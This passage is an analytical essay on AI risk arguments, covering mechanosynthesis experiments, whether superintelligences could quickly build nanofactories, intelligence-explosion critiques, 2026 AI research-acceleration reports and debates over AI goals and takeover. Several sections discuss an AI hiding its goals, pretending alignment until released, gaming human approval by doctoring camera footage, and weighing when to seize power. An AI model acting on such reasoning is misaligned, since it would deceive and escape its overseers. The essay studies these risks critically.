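These results answer the strong form of Smalley's objections. One tool made the chosen reaction happen without extra fingers to hold the surrounding atoms. The tool was not too sticky either, since it usually left the carbon on the silicon. Calculations had put the strengths of the two competing bonds almost level, at 5.20 electronvolts for germanium to carbon and 5.14 for silicon to carbon, which if anything favored the carbon leaving with the tool. Simulations alone therefore could not have ended the argument. The reactions also took place in a vacuum, with no water or any other liquid.

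*Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a cryonics website, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have proved to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these systems. Cryonicists have an interest in this conclusion because they hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but it is correct. Smalley's better argument still holds, because very few reactions work reliably, although there are more than in 2003. He was also right that conditions matter. When CBN's researchers used similar tools on silicon that they had not prepared and coated with hydrogen, they got a wide mixture of products.

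Jones's objection also still holds, because the experiments avoided thermal motion by running close to absolute zero. By the formula above, which ignores quantum effects, cooling an arm from room temperature to 4.4 kelvins makes it wobble about eight times less. titotal was wrong that the field was dead and that placing a pair of carbon atoms on a surface was too hard. But CBN placed its carbon on silicon, so it is still true that the work on diamond failed.

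### How far this is from a nanofactory

The longest carbon chain that Cowie and colleagues built had four atoms. They have not reported building a gear, a bearing, an arm or even a small block of diamond. Their largest pattern is almost flat, so it does little to meet Moriarty's challenge to assemble something three-dimensional, although the four-atom chains rise noticeably above the silicon.

Errors would be a serious problem in building anything bigger. At the rates in the table, the chance of completing all four steps without a failure is about 70%. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, 100 placements in a row would all succeed only about once in 1,400 tries. Drexler's simplest assembler allows an error rate of one in a hundred million, and CBN's error rate for placing a first pair is about seven million times that.

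Inspection and repair could make up some of the difference. *Mechanosynthesis* describes another CBN study, in which a redesigned tool removed silicon atoms in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvins and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvins (−196°C), the temperature of liquid nitrogen. When one operation left a stray silicon atom behind, the researchers found and removed it. But removing one kind of atom from a bare surface is simpler than building with several kinds, and inspecting the site after every operation takes time.

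Cowie and colleagues do not say how long a placement takes. Even if it took only a minute, the rate in *Nanosystems*, a million operations a second, would be 60 million times faster. At that rate, assembling a kilogram of carbon (about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms) from pairs of atoms in 10,000 seconds would still take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. CBN's device is a laboratory microscope in a vacuum chamber, cooled with liquid helium.

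Another obstacle is that each tool can deliver its carbon pair only once, so the researchers then move to another. A factory would need to reload its tools or replace them continually, and to copy itself it would also have to make them, which chemists now do in flasks by ordinary methods. An AI might help close these gaps sooner, but that would take engineering as well as knowledge.

None of this shows that a nanofactory is impossible. The first transistor was also a crude laboratory device, and nobody could have predicted the performance of a modern chip from it. But many other promising laboratory devices never became industries. The experiments make the first step of Drexler's plan much more credible but provide little evidence about the later steps.

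### Whether such machines would outclass living things

The cold and the vacuum matter less for a nanofactory than they might seem to. Factories make computer chips in conditions that would kill a person, but the chips work on a desk. Molecular machines built near absolute zero might likewise work at room temperature.

A free-living replicator would have to build wherever it lived, without a laboratory's vacuum. The bare carbon tip of CBN's tool reacts with almost anything, including oxygen and water, and the researchers keep their silicon samples at a pressure more than three trillion times lower than the atmosphere's. A machine that copied itself in soil or blood would need to carry a sealed, clean workspace inside it, as well as everything it needed to find food and energy. No experiment so far has come close to producing such a machine.

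Some writers expect that machines of this sort would easily beat living things, partly because of how their atoms would be bonded. In diamond, strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, connect every atom to its neighbours in all directions. A protein is a covalent chain, but much weaker forces fold it into shape and hold it there. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, compared with roughly 0.2 for a typical hydrogen bond of the kind that helps hold proteins together. Yudkowsky has used this contrast to argue that evolution left a great deal of room for improvement. Drexler and others have also outlined designs that, by their calculations, would be far faster, more accurate and more energy-efficient than biological systems.

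The comparison of strengths is correct, and nature has surely not found the best possible machines. Evolution can only modify what already exists, so it may never have had a path to machinery made of diamond. But a replicator needs other properties more than strength. Weak bonds let a cell's parts assemble themselves, change shape and separate for reuse. The National Research Council cites the bacterial ribosome, whose 55 or so proteins and several strands of RNA can assemble themselves in a test tube. In a diamond machine, by contrast, something has to place every part. The efficiency advantage is also uncertain, since Freitas estimates that foreseeable methods of building with molecules would waste more energy than plants do when they grow.

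*Engines of Creation* asserts that covalent machines could outcompete life, but strong bonds alone don't show that they would. Bacteria are much better at multiplying than tigers, despite being much weaker. To show that the machines would win, someone would need at least a plausible design for a complete replicator that works in the open air, including its raw materials, energy supply and error rate.

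In the discussion under titotal's article, Daniel Kokotajlo gave about an 80% chance that a general-purpose, self-replicating nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible in principle. titotal put the chance between 0 and 10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the whole process. Both admitted that these were guesses. But if the machine could be made of any material, both thought it at least 95% likely that something could copy itself and be more impressive than existing microbes. Diamond is only one of an enormous number of possible materials. Machines made of protein and DNA already work in warm water, and one team has used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. So even if diamond nanofactories were proved impossible, dangerous replicators much closer to biology might still be possible.

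## Could a superintelligence develop such technology quickly?

A machine can be possible in principle and still take a century to invent. People who warn about nanotechnology often ignore this and assume that a very intelligent AI would soon have the technology. Skeptics also fail to address how quickly a superintelligence could develop it when they cite the slow progress of human chemists, because the results of a few underfunded researchers are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

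### Ideas, computation and experiments

An inventor needs ideas about what might work, computation to narrow them down, and experiments to find out which ones work. A superintelligence would presumably have plenty of ideas, so people who disagree about how quickly it could develop the technology mostly disagree about computation and experiments.

Computation cannot fully replace experiments, because nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large group of atoms. If each of 300 electrons could be in only two states, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which sometimes give different results, as they did for how often the germanium tool would release its carbon. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but it would need measurements to know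 when to trust them.

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal writes that good simulations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. Experiments are also slow, because a chemist has to order parts and wait for them, prepare samples, maintain the equipment, and work out why the last experiment failed. A colleague may have accidentally contaminated the samples, for example. An AI learning Go avoids these delays and can play a hundred thousand games a minute, because the whole game happens inside the computer.

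A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much the slow part of a project matters. If thinking and calculating take up a fraction *p* of the time, and AI makes them *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes 90% of a project's time, instant thinking would make the project only ten times faster. To cut titotal's estimate of at least 60 years to three, an AI would need at least a twentyfold speed-up, which instant thinking could provide only if experiments took up no more than 5% of the time. If they took up more, the AI would also have to run experiments faster, run more of them at once, or manage with fewer. A superintelligence might do all three, but anyone who predicts nanofactories within a few years should explain how it would.

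### The exchange between Kokotajlo and titotal

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that titotal's article had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could produce nanofactories in a few years. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce them soon. But he thought that if the superintelligences needed ten years or more, they would probably find a better way to take over the world. If he is right, slow progress in nanotechnology is not much of a reason to feel safe from AI.

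Kokotajlo began with an extreme case, a galactic empire of superintelligences with a million years to find a workable design. Kokotajlo argued that they would almost certainly find one if it exists, and titotal agreed. Kokotajlo then reduced the resources to a solar system, a planet, and finally a million superintelligences with a few years, asking each time whether they would still have enough ideas, computation and experiments. Nobody knows how much of each they would need, even to the nearest factor of ten, so Kokotajlo spread the estimate over many orders of magnitude.

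Some invented numbers show how this reasoning works. Suppose the number of experiments still needed is between a thousand and a billion, and each of the six factors of ten in that range is equally likely. If the AIs can run *E* experiments in the time available, and *E* is within that range, their chance of running enough is

(log₁₀ *E* − 3) / 6

The chance depends heavily on how much laboratory work the AIs can do. It is 50% with a million experiments and about 17% with ten thousand.

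Kokotajlo's actual estimate was also about 50%, for "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" made of any material. His estimate for a nanofactory made of diamond-like material was about 5%, because even if that material is the best in theory, an adequate material should take far less work. He called these estimates wild guesses. He thought a million superintelligences would easily come up with ideas, but was unsure whether computation or experimental data would hold them back.

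titotal guessed that even a million cooperating superintelligences would not succeed in a few years, because experiments would hold them up. If they relied on people in a laboratory, the work would go at a human pace. If they wanted to do without people, they would need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to help build, and that would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the people would only be acting as the AIs' hands, so the work need not go at a human pace. He also thought the AIs might have an automated laboratory within a year, or a couple of years at most.

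Their estimates differ on this technical point, and neither gave much evidence for their position. Kokotajlo is right that a research project spends much of its time on things other than handling equipment, such as deciding what to try next. But an instrument that takes a day to cool would still take a day if a superintelligence ran the project.

The rest of their disagreement was about cooperation and secrecy. titotal imagined an AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret. Kokotajlo imagined AIs with "an obedient human nation of servants". He had not assumed secrecy, and agreed that it would probably make the job significantly harder. titotal expected some of the AIs to betray the others in return for human help, and some of the people to warn the outside world. titotal also asked why the AIs would need nanotechnology at all if they could control people's minds well enough to prevent this.

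In the last message of the exchange, Kokotajlo asked whether titotal would expect the technology to arrive if the AIs did cooperate and had a nation's help. titotal's answer would have helped, but none came, and the two had partly been estimating different things. In the invented example, the covert project might run ten thousand experiments and the national one a million, so two people who agreed about the chemistry could still give very different odds.

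titotal's question about obedience is a good one. An AI that already commands a nation has much of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give it, so Kokotajlo's scenario does not explain how an AI would get power in the first place. However, a government might willingly build laboratories for an AI that it trusted, in the hope of getting new medicines or weapons. The AI would then need only to hide its goals, not the whole project.

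Another reader, Muireall, observed that engineers chose diamond-like material largely because it is stiff. A softer machine would be more like a cell. Its parts would drift into place, each step would succeed only some of the time, and it would need a system for repair and recycling. If so, giving up diamond might not make the design easier, which weakens Kokotajlo's reason for being ten times more confident about other materials. Ben Snodin, who keeps a database of resources on the risks of nanotechnology, thought that even if AI made progress very fast, molecular manufacturing would come later than other advances because it is so hard. It might still come soon.

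Kokotajlo also argued that the failure of Yudkowsky's particular recipe is very little evidence against nanotechnology, because people in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without being able to guess how it would work. That is true, but birds had already shown them that such flight was possible. The closest natural example for nanotechnology is the living cell, which is a better reason to expect soft machines that work in water than factories made of diamond.

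### Why self-improvement might slow down

Kokotajlo's question assumes that a superintelligence exists. One common argument for expecting one goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

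Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. AIs doing the research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in the researchers.

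A single bottleneck can also slow the whole process. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and an AI could not make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Some limits are physical, since the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance.

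This last argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so whether progress counts as slow depends on which measure matters.

Bostrom put the case for an explosion in a formula:

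rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, so that the effort equals its intelligence, *I*. Suppose also that *I* and recalcitrance both start at 1, with time measured in years. The AI then starts out improving at the same rate in all three cases below, but the results differ greatly.

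| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | just under 1 year |
| Stays at 1 | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | about 7 years |
| Rises as *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | 999 years |

The argument therefore needs evidence about recalcitrance. Bostrom based his case for the top row on past progress in hardware and software, which he took to show that AI's abilities were doubling every 18 months. According to a *Summary* of the paper on an effective altruism forum, Thorstad replies that the diminishing returns from better hardware suggest rising recalcitrance.

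The philosopher David Chalmers defended a weaker claim, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person let him design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

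Thorstad's criticisms of these arguments are fair, but diminishing returns do not stop progress from accelerating if the research effort grows faster than the difficulty. If the next improvement is twice as hard but the AI can now supply three times the effort, it will arrive sooner than the last one did. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis*, a later paper, reaches the more moderate conclusion that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly produce dangerous new abilities quickly. That would be enough for Kokotajlo's argument, which does not need an AI a thousand times more intelligent than anyone, because a million AI researchers somewhat better than the best humans might invent a great deal.

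### How fast AI-led research moved in 2026

Thorstad wrote before anyone had good measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Some were available by the end of 2026, and their results differ greatly between kinds of work.

Mathematics moved fastest. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). An AI working on such a problem can test one idea after another without waiting for anything outside the computer.

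Biology is slower because the designs have to go to a laboratory. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how general-purpose models designed new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and pick candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on these designs showed signs of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026), which summarises a *Nature* news report. That is impressive for a model not built for biology, but OpenAI needed the laboratory to find out which designs bound.

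AI research itself falls somewhere in between, because it needs experiments, but they run on computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train the models was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but regarded that figure as very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

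The finding may also exaggerate the real improvement, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. This is a reasonable motive, but outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

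Anthropic's staff thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's overall progress only doubled. METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls. But Amdahl's law would predict a gap in this direction if AI sped up some parts of the work much more than others.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of jobs writing software to run finished models. They were also weak at planning experiments, which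 weakens the case that AI will need fewer of them.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over. The researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For its successor two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the AI. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in developing ideas for much longer. AI research did not quite have the ready supply of ideas that Kokotajlo describes, but it no longer looked far off.

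Forecasters interpret these results very differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2023, titotal cited even Cotra's earlier estimate of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 as too optimistic about how soon it would arrive. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is much messier than the tests behind such forecasts, and that OpenAI's data from June to October show AI falling further behind their predictions.

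Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more careful than either. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI must provide more research labour, that labour must increase the total research effort even if computing power does not grow faster, and that effort must produce better AI. Davidson now thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than it had seemed. Progress has also roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the strictest theories of bottlenecks. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

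This counts against Thorstad's more general doubts, since ideas for improvement have not run out yet. It does not show which row of the table is right, because one doubling of speed could occur in either a brief spurt or an explosion. Cotra's extrapolation is also conditional.

### What this means for slow experiments

Progress in mathematics and AI research does not automatically transfer to a field like mechanosynthesis, where experiments need vacuum chambers and liquid helium. If AI doubled the speed of that field too, titotal's 60 years would become 30. Reaching three years would require a 20-fold speedup, ten times what METR measured.

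Having to run experiments in sequence is a bigger obstacle than a low success rate. If 11% of an AI's protein designs work, and the successes are independent of each other, a batch of 26 designs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one that works, and a laboratory can test the whole batch at once. But many of the experiments needed to develop a nanofactory have to come one after another. For example, researchers have to make an arm's joints before they can test the arm, and if a joint jams, they have to find out why before they can choose the next one.

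The time a project takes is then roughly the number of successive rounds of experiments multiplied by the length of each round. Three years is enough for about 156 week-long rounds or 36 month-long ones. A million superintelligences could plan far more experiments for each round, but they could not use the results of a round before it finished. Kokotajlo's method leaves this out if it counts only the total number of experiments, because a thousand experiments run one after another could take a thousand times as long as a thousand run at once.

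AI could shorten the rounds of experiments. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to prepare microscope tips and position individual atoms, which are among the most tedious parts of the work. Robots could prepare samples overnight. Making a new kind of tool molecule would be harder to speed up, because the chemistry takes time and may fail.

Reducing the number of rounds would help more, and researchers could measure how well AI does this. They could give an AI a list of mechanosynthesis reactions that nobody has tried and record its predictions of which will work before testing them. If it was nearly always right, even about unfamiliar materials, it could do much of the work by calculation, and Kokotajlo's 50% would begin to seem low. If it was right only about reactions similar to known ones, titotal would have good reason to expect experiments to limit the speed of development.

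The same AI could then direct the building of structures with ten, a hundred and a thousand parts, while researchers counted the rounds each one took. If a thousand parts took only a few more rounds than ten, a nanofactory could realistically be built within a few years. If the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of parts, even a very large number of superintelligences would spend most of their time waiting for rounds to finish.

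## Would an advanced AI have goals that lead to catastrophe?

An AI that could invent nanofactories, or some other decisive technology, would still need a reason to use it against people. The usual argument is that training will give AI the wrong goals, and that power is useful for nearly any goal. Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, takes the danger seriously but thinks this argument has gaps. She lists more than a dozen in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), and allows that someone may be able to fill each one.

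### Whether capable AI must be single-minded

"Goal-directed" can describe very different machines, from a thermostat to a utility maximiser like Mickey's broom, which always takes the action with the highest expected score and so has some use for almost anything. Grace imagines a machine in between that tidies a house by following an enormous number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably produces a tidy house, but it never searches for new ways to do so, and nothing in it pushes it to become more goal-directed.

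Customers may prefer machines of this kind. They will pay for an AI that can take an objective and work out a strategy, but few will want a utility maximiser if such machines tend to destroy whatever their owners forgot to mention. Grace compares this to hiring, where many employers would choose someone who predictably follows the rules over someone who advances the company in ways nobody foresaw.

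Some theorists expect AI to become more single-minded by itself, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, so it has a reason to fix its preferences. But Grace points out that a confused agent may fix them badly, for example by changing how much it values one fruit while leaving its preferences circular. Agents face some pressure to become consistent, but nobody has measured how strong it is or how much consistency would be dangerous.

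The best reply is that people will want AI to do things much harder than tidying. An AI that only followed rules written for familiar situations could not cure a disease that no scientist has been able to cure. To do that, it would have to find a method nobody had thought of, and some of the available methods would involve acquiring money and computers or deceiving people. It would not need to be a perfect utility maximiser to find them. This answers the example of the tidying machine, but it only shows that an AI could find harmful methods. To be dangerous, the AI would also have to be willing to use them. Human scientists search for new methods too, and very few of them steal to pay for their research.

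Grace also doubts that taking over the world would help with most goals. She would like some good romance, for instance, and world domination would be an absurdly expensive way to get it. Suppose an AI values success in seizing power at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation with people at *c*. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt has an expected value of *p*, so an AI that maximises expected value will try only if

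*p* > *c*

An AI that promotes Amazon's sales might get 90% of what it could ever want by cooperating with people, so it would do better by turning against them only if its chance of success was above 90%. An AI that wanted to turn as much of the universe as possible into paperclips would get almost nothing by cooperating, so even a 1% chance could be enough. Greater ability tends to raise the chance of success, *p*, so a goal that is harmless in a weak AI might not stay harmless as the AI becomes more capable. But people can lower *p* with better defences, and can raise *c*, the share of what an AI wants that it can get by cooperating, by giving it goals that are easy to satisfy.

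Short-term goals would also make catastrophe less likely. A chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game has no reason to spend that time raising money for lessons. Grace notes that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI that does. However, if an AI could seize power within a year, a goal three years away would be long-term enough to give it a reason to do so, and companies do want AI that can carry out projects of that length.

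### Whether slightly wrong goals would be disastrous

People disagree about what matters, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Grace infers that "human values" covers a region of possible goals. An AI whose goals fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than a future run by other people. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that training errors will be large enough to put an AI's goals outside the region, not just that training will be imperfect. Nobody knows how large those errors would have to be.

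Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile. If a list of everything people care about left out boredom, the best possible future according to the list might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI that learns faces from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but an AI that learned from a huge number of examples would probably make smaller mistakes.

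Whether small mistakes matter depends on how they are spread across plans. Grace is right if the errors are small for every plan. Suppose the AI's score for a plan never differs from the correct score by more than ε. The AI can then overrate the plan it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

Rare but enormous errors in how an AI scores plans become more dangerous as it compares more of them. Suppose the AI scores nearly every plan perfectly, but one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that it scores above all the good plans. If it compares ten plans, the chance that a disaster is among them is about 0.1%. If it compares 100,000, the chance is over 99.99%, and the AI will pick a disaster. Learned systems often have errors like this. An AI can generate convincing faces, but the picture that a face-recognition program scores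 highest may not look like a face at all.

Training on human approval could easily produce such errors, because people approve of what looks good to them. They might approve equally of a security AI that stops burglars and one that doctors the camera footage. Collecting more examples would not help if people marked both as successes. Grace also mentions a worse possibility, that an AI understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until someone releases it. Its real goal could be almost anything. She thinks the remaining errors could well be very small if developers avoid creating such an AI, but she gives no reason to expect developers to avoid it.

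### Why the argument does not condemn corporations

Grace then rewrites the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, but nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and a company that cared only about revenue would have reasons to gain power in ways that harm society. A corporation can do many things that no individual can. By this reasoning, we should expect corporations to destroy humanity, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem.

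The natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who need a habitable planet and can resign, refuse an order or call a journalist. A company also can't copy its best engineer a million times, and large companies waste a great deal of effort on coordination. AI might have none of these limits. Grace expected this reply, and says the argument then has to include these limits. She is right, because bad goals are not enough for a catastrophe. The world already contains powerful organisations with bad goals, so the argument also has to show that AI will escape the restraints that hold corporations back. An AI that still depended on human staff would be closer to a badly run company than to an extinction threat, while a company that replaced all its staff with AI would lose most of those restraints.

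Grace still considers the risk a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her objections support that conclusion well, because most of them are about quantities that nobody has measured.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more basic objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises:

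1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one already has.

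They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to realize that this is a poor way to spend a life. An AI that surpassed people at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

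If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, there is a problem with the first. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to recognise that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI able to step outside the game in this way should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it. Their example is a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who warn about AI suppose it could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", which seems an arbitrary distinction.

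The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligence could consider both thoughts, but denies that it would have to agree with both. To decide whether something is more important than winning, the program needs a standard of importance, and its only standard is the number of games it wins. By that standard, nothing is more important than winning. The program would also judge adopting a new goal like any other plan, and reject it because it would lead to fewer wins.

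In exceptional cases, an AI could have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI captured by a stronger AI that wants to protect ecosystems. The stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive also adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

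An AI might also change its goals if it discovered moral truth, but only if three disputed claims all hold: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it is enough to make the agent act on it. Häggström calls this combination a "tall order" but does not rule it out, so he counts it as a reason to lower the estimated risk somewhat. Even a perfectly moral AI might not be safe for humanity. If pleasure were all that mattered, it might replace people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

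The argument still works if "intelligence" has a single meaning throughout. Both papers quote a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An AI with enough of this ability would understand electricity, armies and human psychology, and could pass an ethics exam. The first premise is that such an AI could escape human control, and the second is that its goals could conflict with human survival. Together, these premises imply that a catastrophe is possible. The objection now only casts doubt on the second premise, because thinking about its goals might lead the AI to better ones. The evidence from humans is mixed. Intelligent people sometimes improve their goals, but they also use their intelligence to defend the goals they already have.

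Häggström's reply is weakest where it assumes that the AI has one fixed final goal, and he admits that this part of his reasoning is somewhat circular. A trained AI might be more like a person, with many conflicting inclinations, and reflection could then change what it pursues, for better or worse. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed instrumental AI could do enormous damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, and they end by saying they could well be wrong. Their paper identifies a gap in a two-line version of the argument, which careful writers can close by defining their terms.

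### What reviewers found missing from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, so they need to show much more than that catastrophe is possible. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) finds that the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before superintelligence arrives.

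The book compares alignment to building space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against attackers. It also relies heavily on a comparison with natural selection. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests or corrected it. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but argue that superintelligence could be harder to handle in some ways than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. Kraus points out that this is another analogy.

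A better reason for hope is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that seeing a problem inside an AI is easier than fixing it, and that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. They also say people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. This is too strong, since people can reject at least some bad proposals, as Soares himself did when he found the flaws in several designs for an off button. But rejecting a bad solution is much easier than recognising a good one, and one mistaken approval would be enough to cause a disaster. Kraus makes the modest claim that it is hard to rule out an AI that is both useful enough to help and safe enough to use, and the book does not refute it.

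Kraus suggests that other AI systems might oppose a misaligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those systems on their side either, so the machines might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Whether a misaligned AI would win therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is. If it is only moderately hard, many of the other systems may be trustworthy enough to help.

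The book's title and thesis differ on the third question. The thesis applies only if someone builds superintelligence with something like present techniques and understanding, but the title omits this condition. To justify the title's broader claim, Yudkowsky and Soares must show either that superintelligence will arrive before methods improve much or that the improvements will not be enough. They make no firm forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, so they must rely on the second claim.

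They defend it by arguing that no amount of practice on weak AI can prepare people for AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. They compare this to testing a spacecraft on Earth when conditions on Mars are different. They also expect little from public alarm, because "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus objects that they never explain why there should be a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is not.

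In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and the world barely reacts. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic, and events in 2026 support that view. A British government institute and Anthropic itself published accounts of AI models attacking outside systems. Finding these problems doesn't solve them, but people were not ignoring the warning signs as they do in the story.

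Another review, Collier's *More Was Possible* in the magazine Asterisk, argues that the book relies on old assumptions. Collier says Yudkowsky worked out his basic argument by 2008, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. The book now says AI is dangerous because developers grow it instead of crafting it. Collier questions how much the argument can depend on this fact if he reached the same conclusion when he expected the opposite. She also thinks the fact may count against the book's conclusion, since today's systems learn from human writing and tend to misbehave in recognisably human ways. Some chatbots, for example, flatter their users because it keeps people coming back.

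Collier mainly objects to how the book treats fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI below human ability to AI far above it. She argues that the book needs this assumption, because people get only one try at alignment if nothing they learn from earlier systems carries over. Yet the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and Collier disagrees.

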